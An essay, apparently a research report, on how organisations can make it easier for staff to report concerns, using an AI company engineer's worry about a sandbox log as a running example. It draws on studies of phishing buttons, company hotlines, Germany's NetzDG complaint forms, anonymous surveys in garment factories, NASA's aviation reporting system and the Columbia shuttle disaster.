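Accuracy is harder to judge. Lain and colleagues put it at 68%, or 79% if spam counts as a correct report, but the fake emails raise both figures. Of the 7,191 real emails that staff reported, 1,289 (18%) were malicious, 2,371 were spam or unwanted newsletters, and 3,531 were harmless. The 18% figure is the better guide for an AI company, where most reports will concern real log lines rather than faults the safety team planted. A company can tolerate many false alarms if they take little work to check, as they did here, because an automated filter settled all but 689 of the 7,191 emails.

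The correct reports were valuable because one person's click could protect many others. Lain and colleagues took 918 reports of real phishing from the last five months and searched for similar messages. They found 252 large campaigns with 28,830 emails in all. Reports of a fault in a shared sandbox may be useful in the same way. Three engineers on different teams could each see one odd log line and think it too minor to write up, but if each reported it with one click, a reviewer would see a pattern.

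The study can't show how much of this was due to the button, because every participant had one and no group had to forward suspicious emails to the IT department by hand. The company did vary the feedback at random: half of the participants always learned the result of a report, and the other half heard back only if they had reported a legitimate email. People who received confirmation of a correct report went on to report more, but this comparison is weaker than a randomized one because the researchers moved some people between groups. Anyone who was due full feedback but had reported only legitimate emails was put in the comparison group. Most employees whose reports were always wrong had sent just one, so moving them lowers the comparison group's average number of reports whether or not feedback has any effect.

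Phishing is also unusually easy to report, because the email is the evidence, the sender is a stranger, and the IT department wants to know. But an engineer who clicks a button next to a log line may be criticising a colleague's work a few days before a launch. Shortening the form does not reduce that downside, which is the *x* in the rule that a person reports when *p* × *V* > *e* + *x*. Lain and colleagues were unsure whether their results would apply to companies with very specialised IT workers, such as software engineering firms.

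### Hotlines that staff cannot reach

Some people who try to report misconduct never reach a form. In *The Difficulty of Being Good*, Soltes (2018) tested the integrity hotlines of a random sample of 250 large and medium-sized American public companies. These hotlines are the telephone lines, web pages and email addresses through which people can report misconduct. He rang each telephone line, said he wanted to make an anonymous report, and offered to call back once the person answering had confirmed that this was possible. He also followed each web link in the companies' codes of conduct.

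Soltes met at least one obstacle at 49 of the companies (20%). He could not test another 19, partly because they kept the contact details behind a staff login. Most of the 53 obstacles were on the web. The most common was a link to the general page of the firm that ran the hotline, which he found in 20 cases. That firm's staff would tell a caller to ask their own company for the right address. Another 13 web pages were incomplete or did not work. Messages to four email addresses bounced, two telephone lines were dead, and at one company the person who answered did not know that the number was the hotline. *Paper Versus Practice* (Soltes, 2020), the published version of the study, also gives the share of companies with obstacles as one-fifth.

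At some companies, reporting also risked revealing who the reporter was. One email line described as anonymous accepted messages only from company-issued accounts. Thirty-three of the 250 companies (13%) discouraged anonymous reporting in their codes of conduct, often by asking for names or warning that anonymous reports might be hard to investigate.

A broken hotline loses concerns whether the cause is neglect or intent, but neglect is the better explanation. Soltes suggests that companies set up a working hotline and then fail to maintain it. He found that companies with a lower predicted risk of weak financial controls were more likely to have an obstacle to reporting, which would be surprising if companies used obstacles to hide misconduct.

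Soltes tested from outside, using the contact details that companies had published, and some employees may have had newer ones. He also couldn't count the people who met a dead link and gave up. But companies in general probably do worse than his sample, because he left out smaller firms, which are less likely to have a compliance department to maintain a hotline. An AI company could easily run a similar test by having someone outside the compliance team try every published channel once a month, including from a personal phone.

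Soltes then sent each company up to four written inquiries, about possible bribery, manipulated accounts, harassment and discrimination. Besides the complaint, web forms often required details of where and when the events took place, who knew about them, how serious they were and how many times they had happened, so he had to prepare standard answers in advance. Two vendors, NAVEX and Convercent, ran 140 of the 154 web hotlines, and their pages required the same information. Anthropic's line for breaches of its scaling policy also runs on NAVEX, so its staff may face similar questions, although the company may have adapted them.

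He stopped sending the inquiries by telephone because the person who answered sometimes recorded the facts poorly. One call ended unexpectedly after 11 minutes, and when he tried again, the second ended after 13. Companies replied within two weeks to 574 of the 638 inquiries (90%), and the first reply took 4.7 days on average. Most of them wanted more information before they would give any guidance, so many reporters would have had more work to do after completing the form.

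### Facebook's complaint form under German law

In 2018 three social networks gave users in Germany different ways of making the same kind of complaint. The Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG), which had just taken full effect, requires large platforms to delete "manifestly unlawful" posts within 24 hours of a complaint and to publish the number of complaints they receive. It also requires a complaint procedure that is easy to recognise and directly accessible, but leaves the design largely to the platforms (Heldt, 2019, *Reading between the lines and the numbers*). The complaints came from the public, not staff, so they are evidence only about the effect of effort, not about the fear of losing a job.

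Facebook put its NetzDG form on a special page in its Help Center, which users could reach through a link in the site's legal notice, among other routes. An ordinary link for reporting breaches of Facebook's own rules appeared near each post. According to Facebook's *NetzDG Transparency Report* (2018), users of the special form had to supply full contact details, the sections of the German Criminal Code that the post violated, the exact statements or images at issue, the reasons these were illegal, and an electronic signature. Digiday reported that critics attributed Facebook's low number of complaints to the fact that Facebook, unlike YouTube and Twitter, kept the form separate from its ordinary reporting system.

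The numbers differed enormously. The table gives the figures for January to June 2018. HIIG, an internet research institute in Berlin, compiled most of them.

| Platform | Items reported | Items removed or blocked | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 1,704 | 362 | 21.2% |
| YouTube | about 215,000 | 58,297 | 27.1% |
| Twitter | 264,818 | 28,645 | 10.8% |

Facebook received less than 1% as many complaints under Germany's hate speech law as either of the other two platforms. The German justice ministry blamed a complicated, hard-to-find form, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *German Companies Report on the Implementation of New Hate Speech Law*. The justice minister, Christine Lambrecht, said it was exceedingly difficult to complain to Facebook under the law and far easier to complain about breaches of the site's own rules, according to DW.

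Many people who wanted to complain used the ordinary link instead of the form, so the count does not show that the form silenced more than 99% of them. The European Audiovisual Observatory reports that users who wished to report unlawful posts often used that link, and the Federal Office of Justice assumed that the number of such complaints was considerable, according to a statement quoted by The Local. In July 2019 the office fined Facebook €2 million because its published count was incomplete, according to the Library of Congress' *Germany* (2019). Heldt likewise thinks the count cannot be conclusive when the complaint procedure was so hard to recognise.

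Facebook still reviewed complaints sent through the ordinary link, but only against its own rules. It checked a post against the German Criminal Code only if the complaint came through the special form and the post had passed the check against Facebook's rules. The engineer's concern can also miss the review it needs if she finds the safety form too much trouble and mentions the log line in the team chat instead. Her colleagues will know about the problem and may even fix it, but nobody will consider whether the launch review can still rely on tests from that sandbox. The compliance team will also count one report fewer, and may conclude that staff have few concerns.

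Facebook's demanding form does not seem to have kept out weak reports especially well, though a company might defend such a form on those grounds. If that were the form's main effect, Facebook should have removed a much larger share of the items users reported. It removed 21.2%, which was twice Twitter's share but lower than YouTube's. Facebook's next report gives the defence a little more support. The European Audiovisual Observatory found that complaints fell to 500 in the second half of 2018, covering 1,048 alleged offences, while the number of removed posts stayed almost the same at 369. Facebook saw this as a sign of better complaints. It may be right, but people who have learned to use a difficult form do not necessarily have the most serious complaints.

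The comparison is also limited because the three sites had different users, posts and removal rules. Facebook's users had to find the form and then write something close to a legal argument, and the figures cannot separate the effects of these two steps. Requiring full contact details and a signature may also have put off people who would not have minded the writing.

### What a click leaves out

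A button in the engineer's log viewer could attach the log lines, the time, the model version and the sandbox settings. Software can collect all of this more reliably than she can, but she would have to explain that the sandbox should have had no connection, that the model had not done this in earlier tests, and that Wednesday's review depends on the results. *The Safety Action Feedback and Engagement (SAFE) Loop*, a paper on incident reporting in American hospitals, argues that first-hand witnesses are uniquely able to describe the conditions that led to an incident, and that they may forget these details quickly. If nobody asks the engineer for her account until after the launch, she may no longer remember enough to give a good one.

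A report with few details can also get a bad answer. One of Soltes's inquiries concerned a city council member who wanted to use the company's car park for his child's school, and who might later influence zoning decisions that affected the company. Most companies asked for more details, but 46 gave a definite answer on the facts they had, with 52% approving the request and 47% rejecting it. Local rules may explain some of the difference, but a reporter who gave one of these 46 companies a short account of an ambiguous situation had roughly even odds of hearing that it was fine. A safety reviewer who gets one log line from a sandbox they have never used has a similar problem, because they must also judge an ambiguous situation from very little information.

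A written case can supply the missing context, but writing one is hardest for people who are still unsure. Facebook expected users to name the section of the criminal code that a post violated. The 886 reports in the first half of 2018 cited 2,461 violations, an average of nearly three each. Many reports covered more than one post, but some users were probably also choosing every offence that might fit. Facebook's trained reviewers were not always sure either, and the company consulted outside lawyers on 54 of the reports.

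On an AI company's form, the equivalent questions would be which commitment the model or the team has broken, and how severe the harm could be. On Thursday afternoon, the engineer can't answer either one. If she has to choose a severity, a low rating may put her report last in the queue, and a high one may make her look alarmist if someone turns out to have opened the connection on purpose. If she spends the weekend finding out, or waits until she is certain, the launch may be over before she reports. Allowing "I don't know" as an answer takes the company almost no effort. Lain and colleagues make a similar recommendation for phishing, saying that where a second check exists, a company can encourage staff to report when in doubt.

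Splitting the work into two steps would keep most of the speed of a click without giving up the written account. The engineer first sends a short alert with a sentence or two on why the log line worries her, and writes the full case only if a reviewer asks for it. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the alert takes her 15 minutes, the full case still takes 8 hours, and she thinks there is a 50% chance that a reviewer will ask for it. Her expected effort falls from 8 hours to 0.25 + 0.5 × 8 = 4.25 hours. If *p* × *V* is 10 and *x* is 4, as they were when effort was her main obstacle, the alert is worth sending because her expected effort plus *x* is 4.25 + 4 = 8.25, which is less than 10. If she had to write the full case at the start, the total would be 8 + 4 = 12, and she would keep quiet.

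A reviewer's request would also raise her estimate of the odds. If nobody will fix the sandbox without first asking her for details, the request doubles her estimate of *p* from 0.25 to 0.5. Eight hours of writing now has an expected gain of 20, and she knows that someone has read the alert.

The calculation depends on reviewers taking a short alert seriously. If she thinks its lack of detail lowers the chance of a fix from 0.25 to 0.2, her expected gain drops to 8, just under the burden of 8.25, and she stays silent. Saving effort therefore helps little if short alerts have a reputation for achieving nothing. None of the studies of hospital forms, buttons or complaint procedures tested such a two-step design against a single long form, so the size of the benefit is a guess.

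The two-step route also needs a way to reach the reporter. At four of the companies that Soltes called, the hotline was an answering machine or answering service. Callers could leave an anonymous message, but the company could not ask them questions unless they gave up their anonymity.

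## Whether the reporter can be identified

A reviewer who wants more detail needs a way to contact the engineer, but it may also help an angry manager identify her. Her fear of that manager is part of *x*, the expected personal cost in the reporting rule. *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations* (Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues, 2023) treats this cost as the chance that a report leaks, multiplied by a penalty that grows as others become surer who sent it. A company can leak a report in this sense just by acting on it. If it sends the accused manager on a training course, for example, he can work out that somebody complained.

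Much of the research on retaliation concerns harassment rather than technical faults. Boudreau and colleagues cite evidence from Dahl and Knepper that American employers use the threat of dismissal to stop workers from reporting sexual harassment, and they warn that complaints may be rarest where harassment is worst. They add that a witness runs the same risk of retaliation as a victim but may gain less from reporting. The engineer is in the witness's position, because the leaking sandbox has not harmed her and she would risk retaliation mostly for other people's benefit.

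### Four ways to handle a name

If the engineer signs her report, the reviewer can ask her what she saw, and her record as a careful tester supports her claim. But everyone who handles the report learns who wrote it, so only the rules against retaliation protect her.

With confidential reporting, the person who first receives the report can still ask the reporter questions. Her safety depends on whether he keeps his promise not to reveal her name, and on whether the infrastructure lead guesses that she made the report when a reviewer suddenly takes an interest in one sandbox.

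An anonymous channel with two-way messages, such as OpenAI's Integrity Line, keeps the reporter's name from the company. Typically the reporter receives a case number and a password, and logs in later to read and answer questions. If an engineer reports a concern about a system due for launch review on Wednesday and does not log in again before then, the questions go unanswered until after the review.

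The fourth arrangement is an *information escrow*, in which an independent agent holds a report until somebody else makes a matching one. Ayres and Unkovic (2012), in *Information Escrows*, proposed it mainly for sexual harassment, where the first accuser is often alone in facing attacks on her credibility. The agent forwards her allegation to the authorities only when a set number of people have accused the same person. Until then, her employer does not know the report exists. She cannot tell whether hers is the first report or the one that triggers the release. Investigators can also be more confident that matching details were not copied from another accuser, unless the accusers colluded.

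Ayres and Unkovic favoured releasing reports to investigators once a fixed number had arrived, either two or possibly three. They also considered letting each accuser choose the number, but expected this to produce fewer investigations. In their example, five people accuse the same man. In order of arrival, they want at least 4, 99, 2, 3 and 4 accusers, including themselves, before their reports are released. The third person would go ahead in a group of two, but nobody else would, so nothing is released. Nothing is released after the fourth report either, because only two people would accept a group of three. The fifth report completes a group of four, whose reports are released, while the agent keeps the report from the person who wanted 99.

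Some held reports will never be matched with another, so Ayres and Unkovic would let people turn a held report into an ordinary complaint at any time. They leaned towards forbidding withdrawals for a year or two, so that nobody could file a report just to find out whether others existed.

An escrow has two drawbacks for the engineer. The agent matches reports by the person they accuse, and she is not accusing anyone. The agent would have to match reports by sandbox or model instead, which means reading technical reports and recognising the same fault in two different descriptions. Her report could also stay with the agent until long after Wednesday. An escrow suits a slower problem better, such as a research lead who regularly pressures testers to soften their findings, because several people are likely to know about it and each may be waiting for someone else to report first.

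### Why a small team gives little cover

Only three people could have written an unsigned report about the sandbox log. Suppose the engineer held back by fear in the earlier example faces a personal risk *x* of 15 if the manager knows she wrote the report. If she leaves it unsigned, and he thinks all three are equally likely to have written it and is only a third as likely to punish her, *x* falls to 5. With the two-hour form, her effort and personal risk then add up to 7, which is less than her expected gain of 10, so she reports.

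But the three people with access to the log are rarely equally likely to have written the report. One may have been on holiday on Thursday, and another may have built the sandbox and so be unlikely to report it. The manager may also remember that the engineer asked at lunch about the network block. If he can rule out the other two, *x* is 15 again and she stays silent. If he can't, he may treat all three with suspicion, so her report could harm two uninvolved colleagues.

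Computer records can further narrow down who made a report. *Workplace Surveillance and Insider Threat Risk Management* (2026), a review of how employers monitor staff, lists email and phone monitoring, log analysis and tools that analyse user behaviour. It adds that monitoring also covers personal devices connected to company systems. A reporting form that collects no names gives little protection if access records show that one person opened the log four times on Thursday evening.

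The reviewer can protect the engineer by treating her report as a tip and repeating the test himself. He can then show the infrastructure lead his own log instead of hers. This is better than having her leave out details, which would give him less to work with.

### An experiment in garment factories

Boudreau and colleagues tested whether people report more when no single report proves anything. They worked with a Bangladeshi clothing manufacturer that employs more than 25,000 people, and surveyed 2,245 workers at two of its plants by phone, outside working hours. The interviewers asked whether the worker's line supervisor had threatened, physically harassed or sexually harassed them in the past year. The researchers later dropped 102 interviews, nearly all by one interviewer who had not followed the protocol.

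The researchers randomly assigned workers to different versions of the survey. About half answered directly. For the others, the system kept every "yes" and changed a fifth of the "no" answers to "yes". Interviewers explained this beforehand and told workers that theirs would never be the only yes. The researchers call this method *hard garbling*. In a 1965 version, respondents roll a die in private and must say yes if it shows certain numbers. Frightened people often ignore the die, so Boudreau and colleagues had the system switch the answers instead.

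The company can still work out how many workers meant yes. If *q* is the share who did and *R* is the share of recorded yeses, then

*R* = *q* + 0.2 × (1 − *q*), so *q* = (*R* − 0.2) / 0.8

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 workers answer yes. The system switches about 180 of the 900 "no" answers to "yes", so it records about 280 yeses. The company can then calculate the correct share as (0.28 − 0.2) / 0.8 = 0.10. But a supervisor who sees one worker's recorded yes can be only about 36% sure that she answered yes, since only 100 of the 280 are real.

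This protection makes the estimate less precise. If the system decides separately for each worker whether to force a yes, the number of switched answers varies around 180 with a standard deviation of 12. Dividing by 800 gives an error of 1.5 percentage points, so the company would usually get an estimate between about 7% and 13%. Asking all 1,000 workers directly would avoid this error, but frightened workers would say no. Boudreau and colleagues reduced the error by fixing the number of forced yeses in advance, at two in every ten answers. The estimate then varies only with how many forced yeses fall on workers who would have said yes anyway, which cuts the error in the example to about half a percentage point.

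If the system forces a fixed number of yeses, a manager of a small team may be able to tell that somebody complained. For example, if he knows that it forced exactly two in a team of ten and he sees three, he can be certain that there was a real complaint, though not who made it. If the system decides separately for each worker, he can't be certain, but the number of forced yeses then varies by more than the single real complaint the company is trying to detect. Boudreau and colleagues accepted the weaker protection of a fixed number because they wanted to study teams, but they suggest deciding separately for each worker where leaks are a serious danger.

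The table shows the main results. The first column gives the answers of workers who were asked directly and named their team and supervisor, as in an ordinary interview.

| Harassment by supervisor | Yes, asked directly | Added by switching (standard error) | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threatening behaviour | 9.9% | 4.5 points (1.5) | 45% |
| Physical harassment | 1.5% | 4.4 points (1.2) | 290% |
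| Sexual harassment | 1.8% | 4.8 points (1.1) | 271% |

The three effects are almost the same in percentage points, but the relative increases differ widely because few workers admitted physical or sexual harassment when asked directly. Across all versions of the survey that used switching, Boudreau and colleagues estimate that 7.7% of workers reported sexual harassment. They calculate that the company's own channels would have picked up 1.87%, about a quarter of that. The effect on reports of threats was 12.2 percentage points among men and 2.7 among women.

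Some workers also had a longer, friendlier conversation with the interviewer before the sensitive questions, and some did not have to name their team or supervisor. Neither change had a clear effect by itself, which suggests that deleting a field or two from a company's reporting form may not be enough to make staff feel safe. However, the researchers got the workers' phone numbers from the company, so workers may have assumed that the interviewer already knew who they were.

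The switching may not explain the whole effect. The interviewers also told workers in this group that the system made it safe to report a problem, and that reassurance might have been enough. To check, the researchers asked everyone directly, after the harassment questions, whether supervisors obstructed requests for leave. Workers in the switching group were no more likely to say yes, so they do not seem to have become more trusting in general. Boudreau and colleagues still consider the question open, and suggest a trial that uses the same wording but forces a yes only one time in a hundred.

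Confusion is a less likely explanation. In the switching group, 8.8% of workers got at least one of two test questions about the method wrong. When the researchers counted all of those workers' answers about harassment as no, the effects were still between 3.6 and 3.8 points.

An AI company could hide its response to a report in a similar way, although a yes-or-no survey could not carry a sandbox log. If the safety team re-tested ten of the company's fifty sandboxes at random before each launch, an eleventh test prompted by a report would not stand out. The engineer's manager would have no good reason to think that the reviewer had come because of a complaint. Nobody seems to have tried this with AI staff. The extra tests take time, but they may also find unnoticed faults.

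The factory survey also gives some idea of how often an escrow would find a match. Among teams where at least one worker reported threats, only 17% had a second worker who did. The figure was 14% for physical harassment and 8% for sexual harassment. Boudreau and colleagues conclude that a company that waits for a second victim will miss most cases. In an earlier draft, Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues (2022) counted any form of harassment as a match and found a second report in 57% of teams with at least one. The result therefore depends heavily on what the agent treats as a match.

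The low figures probably understate how useful an escrow would be, because they cover only about seven interviewed workers per team, while the teams had 53 members on average. Where only one of the seven was a victim, there may have been others among the remaining 46 members, who could also use an escrow.

### Whether an anonymous channel adds reports

The factory workers could not choose between channels, so extra reports in one version of the survey were not diverted from another. In a company with several channels, a new anonymous line may attract people who would otherwise have stayed silent or people who would have given their names.

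Accounting researchers have studied anonymous reporting because the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires the audit committees of American public companies to provide an anonymous channel for concerns about accounting. Kaplan and Schultz (2007), in *Intentions to Report Questionable Acts*, found that people were less likely to say they would use non-anonymous channels when an anonymous one existed. The quality of the internal audit department generally made no difference.

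In a hypothetical company, 100 employees each notice a fault. Without an anonymous line, 30 of them report it by name. With one, 20 report by name and 15 anonymously, so the total rises by only 5 even though the line receives 15 reports. If reviewers fix half of the faults reported by name and 30% of those reported anonymously, the number of fixes falls from 15 to 14.5.

Whether reviewers do so much worse with anonymous reports depends on the channel. As Kaplan, Pany and colleagues point out in *An examination of the effects of procedural safeguards*, audit committees have great flexibility in how they meet the requirement, so an "anonymous channel" could be an answering machine or a system with two-way messages. The ten people who switched in the example also benefited by reporting at less risk to themselves.

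Confidential reporting may offer much of the same benefit as anonymous reporting. When 122 auditors rated how likely they would be to report wrongdoing in three invented cases, they were less willing if the report would disclose their identity. Their willingness did not differ significantly between anonymous reporting and a promise to protect their identity. A sample of that size could miss a modest difference. If the two are similar, though, a confidential channel is better for a technical concern because the reviewer can speak to the reporter.

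A company can also ask staff whether they have concerns. *An examination of the effect of inquiry and auditor type* reports that participants in an experiment were more willing to report fraud to an auditor who asked them about it than to one who did not. They also preferred an internal auditor to an external one, so staff may be reluctant to trust an outside escrow agent. In all of these accounting studies, participants said what they would do in hypothetical cases. The factory workers described their own supervisors, so their answers are better evidence of how real fear affects reporting.

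### What investigators lose without a name

Investigators object to anonymity partly because they cannot ask the reporter questions. Two-way messages solve much of this problem, but only if the reporter keeps logging in, and explaining a sandbox in writing is slow. Investigators also do not know who the reporter is. This matters less when she sends a log that shows an outside connection, because anyone can check it. But if she writes that the tests understate what the model can do, the reviewer has to rely more on her judgement without knowing whether she has run such tests for five years or for a week. She could describe her experience, but in a small team that may identify her.

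Anonymity might also encourage false reports, since a liar has less to fear. Boudreau and colleagues checked whether workers who could become supervisors were making false accusations in the hope of taking a supervisor's job. They looked at workers with at least eight years of schooling, the informal requirement for the job, and found that the switching did not consistently affect their answers more than other workers' answers. But the company used only the totals, so a lie could not have removed a particular supervisor. Staff would be more tempted to lie if an anonymous report could delay a rival team's launch.

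The risk of false reports depends on what the company does with them. Boudreau and colleagues think that a noisy report could justify a training course or a closer annual review but not a dismissal. At AI companies, a reviewer can often check a technical concern by repeating a test, so a false claim about a sandbox is much easier to disprove than one about what a supervisor said in private.

### The Aviation Safety Reporting System

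American aviation has a reporting system whose staff can ask reporters questions before erasing their names. NASA (2021) traces it to a crash in December 1974, when TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain on its approach to Dulles airport after a misunderstanding with air traffic control, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had the same misunderstanding and narrowly missed the same mountain. They told their company, which had no means of sharing the warning with other airlines.

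The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in 1976. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation and can penalise pilots, pays for it, but the reports go to the space agency NASA. Pilots, controllers, mechanics, cabin crew and others can report online or by post. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts screen each report within five working days. The staff are experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics, so reporters don't have to explain the basics. An analyst may phone the reporter to clarify something before NASA removes the identifying details. NASA returns the part of the form with the reporter's name as proof of filing and destroys the original report. If analysts choose a report for fuller study, a version without names goes into a public database.

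The FAA also offers reporters limited immunity. If a pilot has broken a rule, it may still record a violation, but it will not fine her or suspend her certificate if she meets four conditions:

- She broke the rule inadvertently.
- The case did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
- The FAA has not found her in violation in the previous five years.
- She sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when she became aware of it or should have.

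NASA's reporting system received about 400 reports a month in its early days and 8,841 a month in 2023, bringing the total to 2,068,784 by the end of that year. Air traffic has also grown since 1976, so these numbers do not show whether crews report a larger share of the problems they notice. About 42% of reports do not involve a violation, according to AOPA, a pilots' association, so immunity is not the only reason crews report. In 2012 the system's director told NBAA, a business aviation group, that it had never broken a reporter's confidentiality in 36 years and a million reports. She was describing her own programme, but reporting would probably not have grown steadily if pilots had often seen confidentiality broken.

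An AI company could copy the immunity by promising not to discipline staff who promptly report their own accidental breaches. If the engineer had left the connection open herself, she would then have a reason to say so before Wednesday. The promise would help her less if she were reporting another person's mistake, because her manager could still punish her informally. The FAA's waiver has the same limit, since it covers the regulator's penalties but not how an airline treats its crew.

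Removing names would be harder to copy. Many crews use the same runway, so a report about its markings could have come from any of them, while only three people could have written about the sandbox log. NASA also has no power to correct faults, so it has to send alerts to organisations that do. It had issued 7,436 alerts by the end of 2023, about one for every 278 reports. One alert led an FAA office to arrange a correction to a chart that showed the wrong direction for a holding pattern. An outside body for AI staff would likewise have to ask the company to fix the sandbox, and the company would know from the alert which team to look at, even if it contained no names.

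## Supervisors as first recipients and approvers

An outside system like NASA's keeps a reporter's boss out of the matter, but many employees who report a problem tell their boss. The Ethics and Compliance Initiative (ECI), which surveys employees around the world about conduct at work, asked whom people had told about misconduct they had seen. In November 2021, 44% had told a supervisor, 27% a manager, 25% an ethics or compliance department and 24% human resources, according to EBCI Office of Internal Audit and Ethics' *Reporting of Observed Misconduct* (2022), a short brief from a tribal government's auditors. These shares add up to 120%, so some people told more than one recipient, and between 44% and 71% must have told a supervisor or a manager.

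These figures cover reports of misconduct. An engineer with a technical concern may be even more likely to start with her manager, because he knows the project, but nobody seems to have measured this. The split may also have changed. ECI's *2023 Global Business Ethics Survey Report* (2023) draws on a later round of interviews in 42 countries.

### An option, a custom or a veto

The survey does not separate people who chose to report to their supervisor from people who thought they had to. A supervisor can have three different roles in a reporting system.

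If an engineer can report a concern to her manager, the safety team or a hotline, and nobody minds which she chooses, a bad manager does little harm because she can avoid him.

In many workplaces, colleagues expect an employee to take a concern to her manager before anyone else, even though the rules allow other routes. OpenAI encourages this custom by preferring to settle safety concerns in normal working meetings, although its policy lets staff go elsewhere without a manager's agreement. If she goes elsewhere first, her manager will see that she did not trust him, which adds to her personal cost *x*. She may also feel disloyal. One employee Milliken and colleagues interviewed at a financial services firm liked her boss and thought that going above him would put him in a bad position. A fifth of the interviewees mentioned harm to somebody else as a reason for keeping quiet.

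A pre-approval requirement lets the supervisor veto the engineer's report. If he does, she can continue only by disobeying him, and he can then discipline her for ignoring procedure without having to mention the sandbox.

A company's written policy may give supervisors the first of these roles while in practice they play the third. Asking employees what happened to the last person who bypassed their manager is probably a better way to learn which role supervisors play than reading the policy.

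### What several approvers do to a concern

Pre-approval can seem harmless if each manager passes on most of what he receives. But the losses multiply. If each of *n* approvers independently passes on a concern with probability *q*, it reaches the decision-maker with probability

*P* = *q*ⁿ

If three approvers in sequence each pass on 80% of the concerns they receive, about half get through all three (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51). For 80% to get through, each approver would have to pass on about 93%.

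Suppose the company adds a direct line that always delivers, and a share *d* of reporters use it. Then

*P* = *d* + (1 − *d*) × *q*ⁿ

If 30% use the line, *P* rises to 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.51 = 0.66. The table gives the result for other chains.

| Approvers | *q* = 0.8, no direct line | *q* = 0.8, 30% use a direct line | *q* = 0.9, no direct line | *q* = 0.9, 30% use a direct line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
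| 1 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| 3 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.71 |

Removing one of three approvers raises *P* from 0.51 to 0.64, almost as much as adding the direct line. Doing both would raise *P* to 0.75.

The figure of 0.66 depends on who uses the line. *P* would stay at 0.51 if managers would have passed on every concern sent through the line anyway, and would reach 0.81 if they would have blocked them all. A company therefore gains most from a direct line when the people with the least receptive managers know about it. Real lines also lose some reports, since some hotlines that Soltes rang did not work.

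The formula also assumes that each approver decides independently. In practice, they attend the same meetings and answer for the same launch date, so an objection that seems weak to one will probably seem weak to the next. Suppose half of all concerns are welcome, and each approver passes on 95% of those but only 65% of the unwelcome half. The average is still 80%. Three approvers will deliver 86% of the welcome concerns and 27% of the unwelcome ones, or 57% overall. This total is higher than the formula's 51%, but the company loses nearly three-quarters of the unwelcome concerns.

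A more serious omission is that staff who expect a refusal may not report at all. For the engineer with the two-hour form, effort and personal cost add up to 6 hours. If her report goes straight to the reviewers, she expects a gain worth 10 hours. Two approvers who each pass on 80% of reports reduce that to 6.4, so she still reports. A third reduces it to 5.1, which is less than 6, so she doesn't. Her personal cost would probably also rise, because every approver learns her name.

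No approver has refused her, so the company's records contain no sign that the third approver made any difference. The records may even make the managers look generous. A manager can pass on 95% of the concerns he receives because his team brings him only those he is likely to accept.

Approval also takes time. If each of three managers needs two working days, a report the engineer submits on Thursday afternoon won't get final approval until Friday of the following week. That is two days after the launch review, so for her the delay has the same effect as a refusal.

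### Why staff keep quiet in front of a boss

About half (51%) of the 40 employees in the study by Milliken and colleagues said they were generally comfortable raising problems with the people above them, and 23% said they were not. The remaining 27% could speak only to certain people, such as their immediate boss, or only about certain subjects. Most of these could discuss a specific task or project but not wider problems in the organisation. The engineer might find it easy to tell her manager that the sandbox leaks, but much harder to tell him that the launch should not rely on its results.

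The subjects that people avoided are awkward to raise in any system where concerns go to a supervisor first. The most common was the performance or competence of a colleague or boss, which 37.5% mentioned, followed by problems with how the organisation worked (35%). Disagreement with a company decision or a boss's position was a subject that 22.5% had kept quiet about. A man at a non-profit said that he and his colleagues generally didn't tell project directors when they saw flaws in the research process. A concern about a model's safety tests could fit all of these categories, and the supervisor who receives it may have designed the tests.

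Some people speak up but soften the message. Milliken and colleagues cite several older studies in which subordinates played down bad news when they reported it to superiors. The evidence on who does this most is inconsistent, but people who want promotion and do not trust their supervisor seem the most likely to do it. The engineer's "these results may be invalid" could become "minor network issue, under investigation" after three managers have each summarised it, and the formula would still count the message as delivered.

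A supervisor's openness to input seems to affect whether staff speak up. Elizabeth Morrison, Kelly See and Caitlin Pan found that feeling powerless contributes to silence, based on a laboratory experiment, a survey of healthcare workers and a survey across many industries, according to NYU Stern's *Why Employees Often Don’t Speak Up*. IEDP's *Why Don’t Employees Speak-Up?* reports that the effect was significantly weaker among people who thought their supervisor was open to input.

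But an open supervisor may not be enough to get staff to speak up. *Speaking Up to Higher-Ups* (Detert and Treviño, 2010), an interview study at a high-technology company, found that leaders further up the hierarchy also influenced whether employees spoke to their immediate boss. In Milliken's study, 30% of interviewees blamed the organisation's structure or culture for their silence, compared with 20% who blamed an unsupportive or unapproachable supervisor. The difference is only four people, but it suggests that training supervisors to listen will not help staff who are afraid of more senior leaders.

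### The requests for pictures of Columbia

The loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003 is an unusually well-documented case of a technical concern that failed to get past several layers of management. Almost 82 seconds after launch, a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank and hit the underside of the left wing. The foam was up to 27 inches long and travelling at more than 400 miles per hour relative to the shuttle, according to a teaching case from NASA (2011). Engineers who studied the launch film wanted to know how badly it had damaged the wing. The American military could try to photograph Columbia in orbit if NASA requested it.

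Engineers and managers made three separate requests for pictures. The first came from Bob Page, who chaired the group that examined photographs of the launch. He contacted Wayne Hale, a shuttle manager who had a Top Secret clearance and knew how to ask the military for images, according to the accident report as reproduced by Spaceflight Now. Rodney Rocha, a chief engineer at the Johnson Space Center, made another request through his engineering managers.

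The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that managers wanted to know whether there was a formal requirement for the pictures. Nobody had submitted one through the proper chain, and on 22 January NASA cancelled the request it had already made to the Defense Department. The engineers needed the pictures to learn whether the damage was dangerous, but they had to show that it might be dangerous to establish a requirement for the pictures.

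Linda Ham, who led the mission management team, later said that she never learned of the requests. The New York Times (2003) reported that she had heard somebody wanted pictures and spent much of 22 January trying to find out who. One of the places she asked was the Mission Evaluation Room, where middle managers dealt with engineering problems during flights and where Rocha was working. If Ham's account is right, the manager who could approve the request was looking for the engineers who had made it, but the people between them did not put them in touch.

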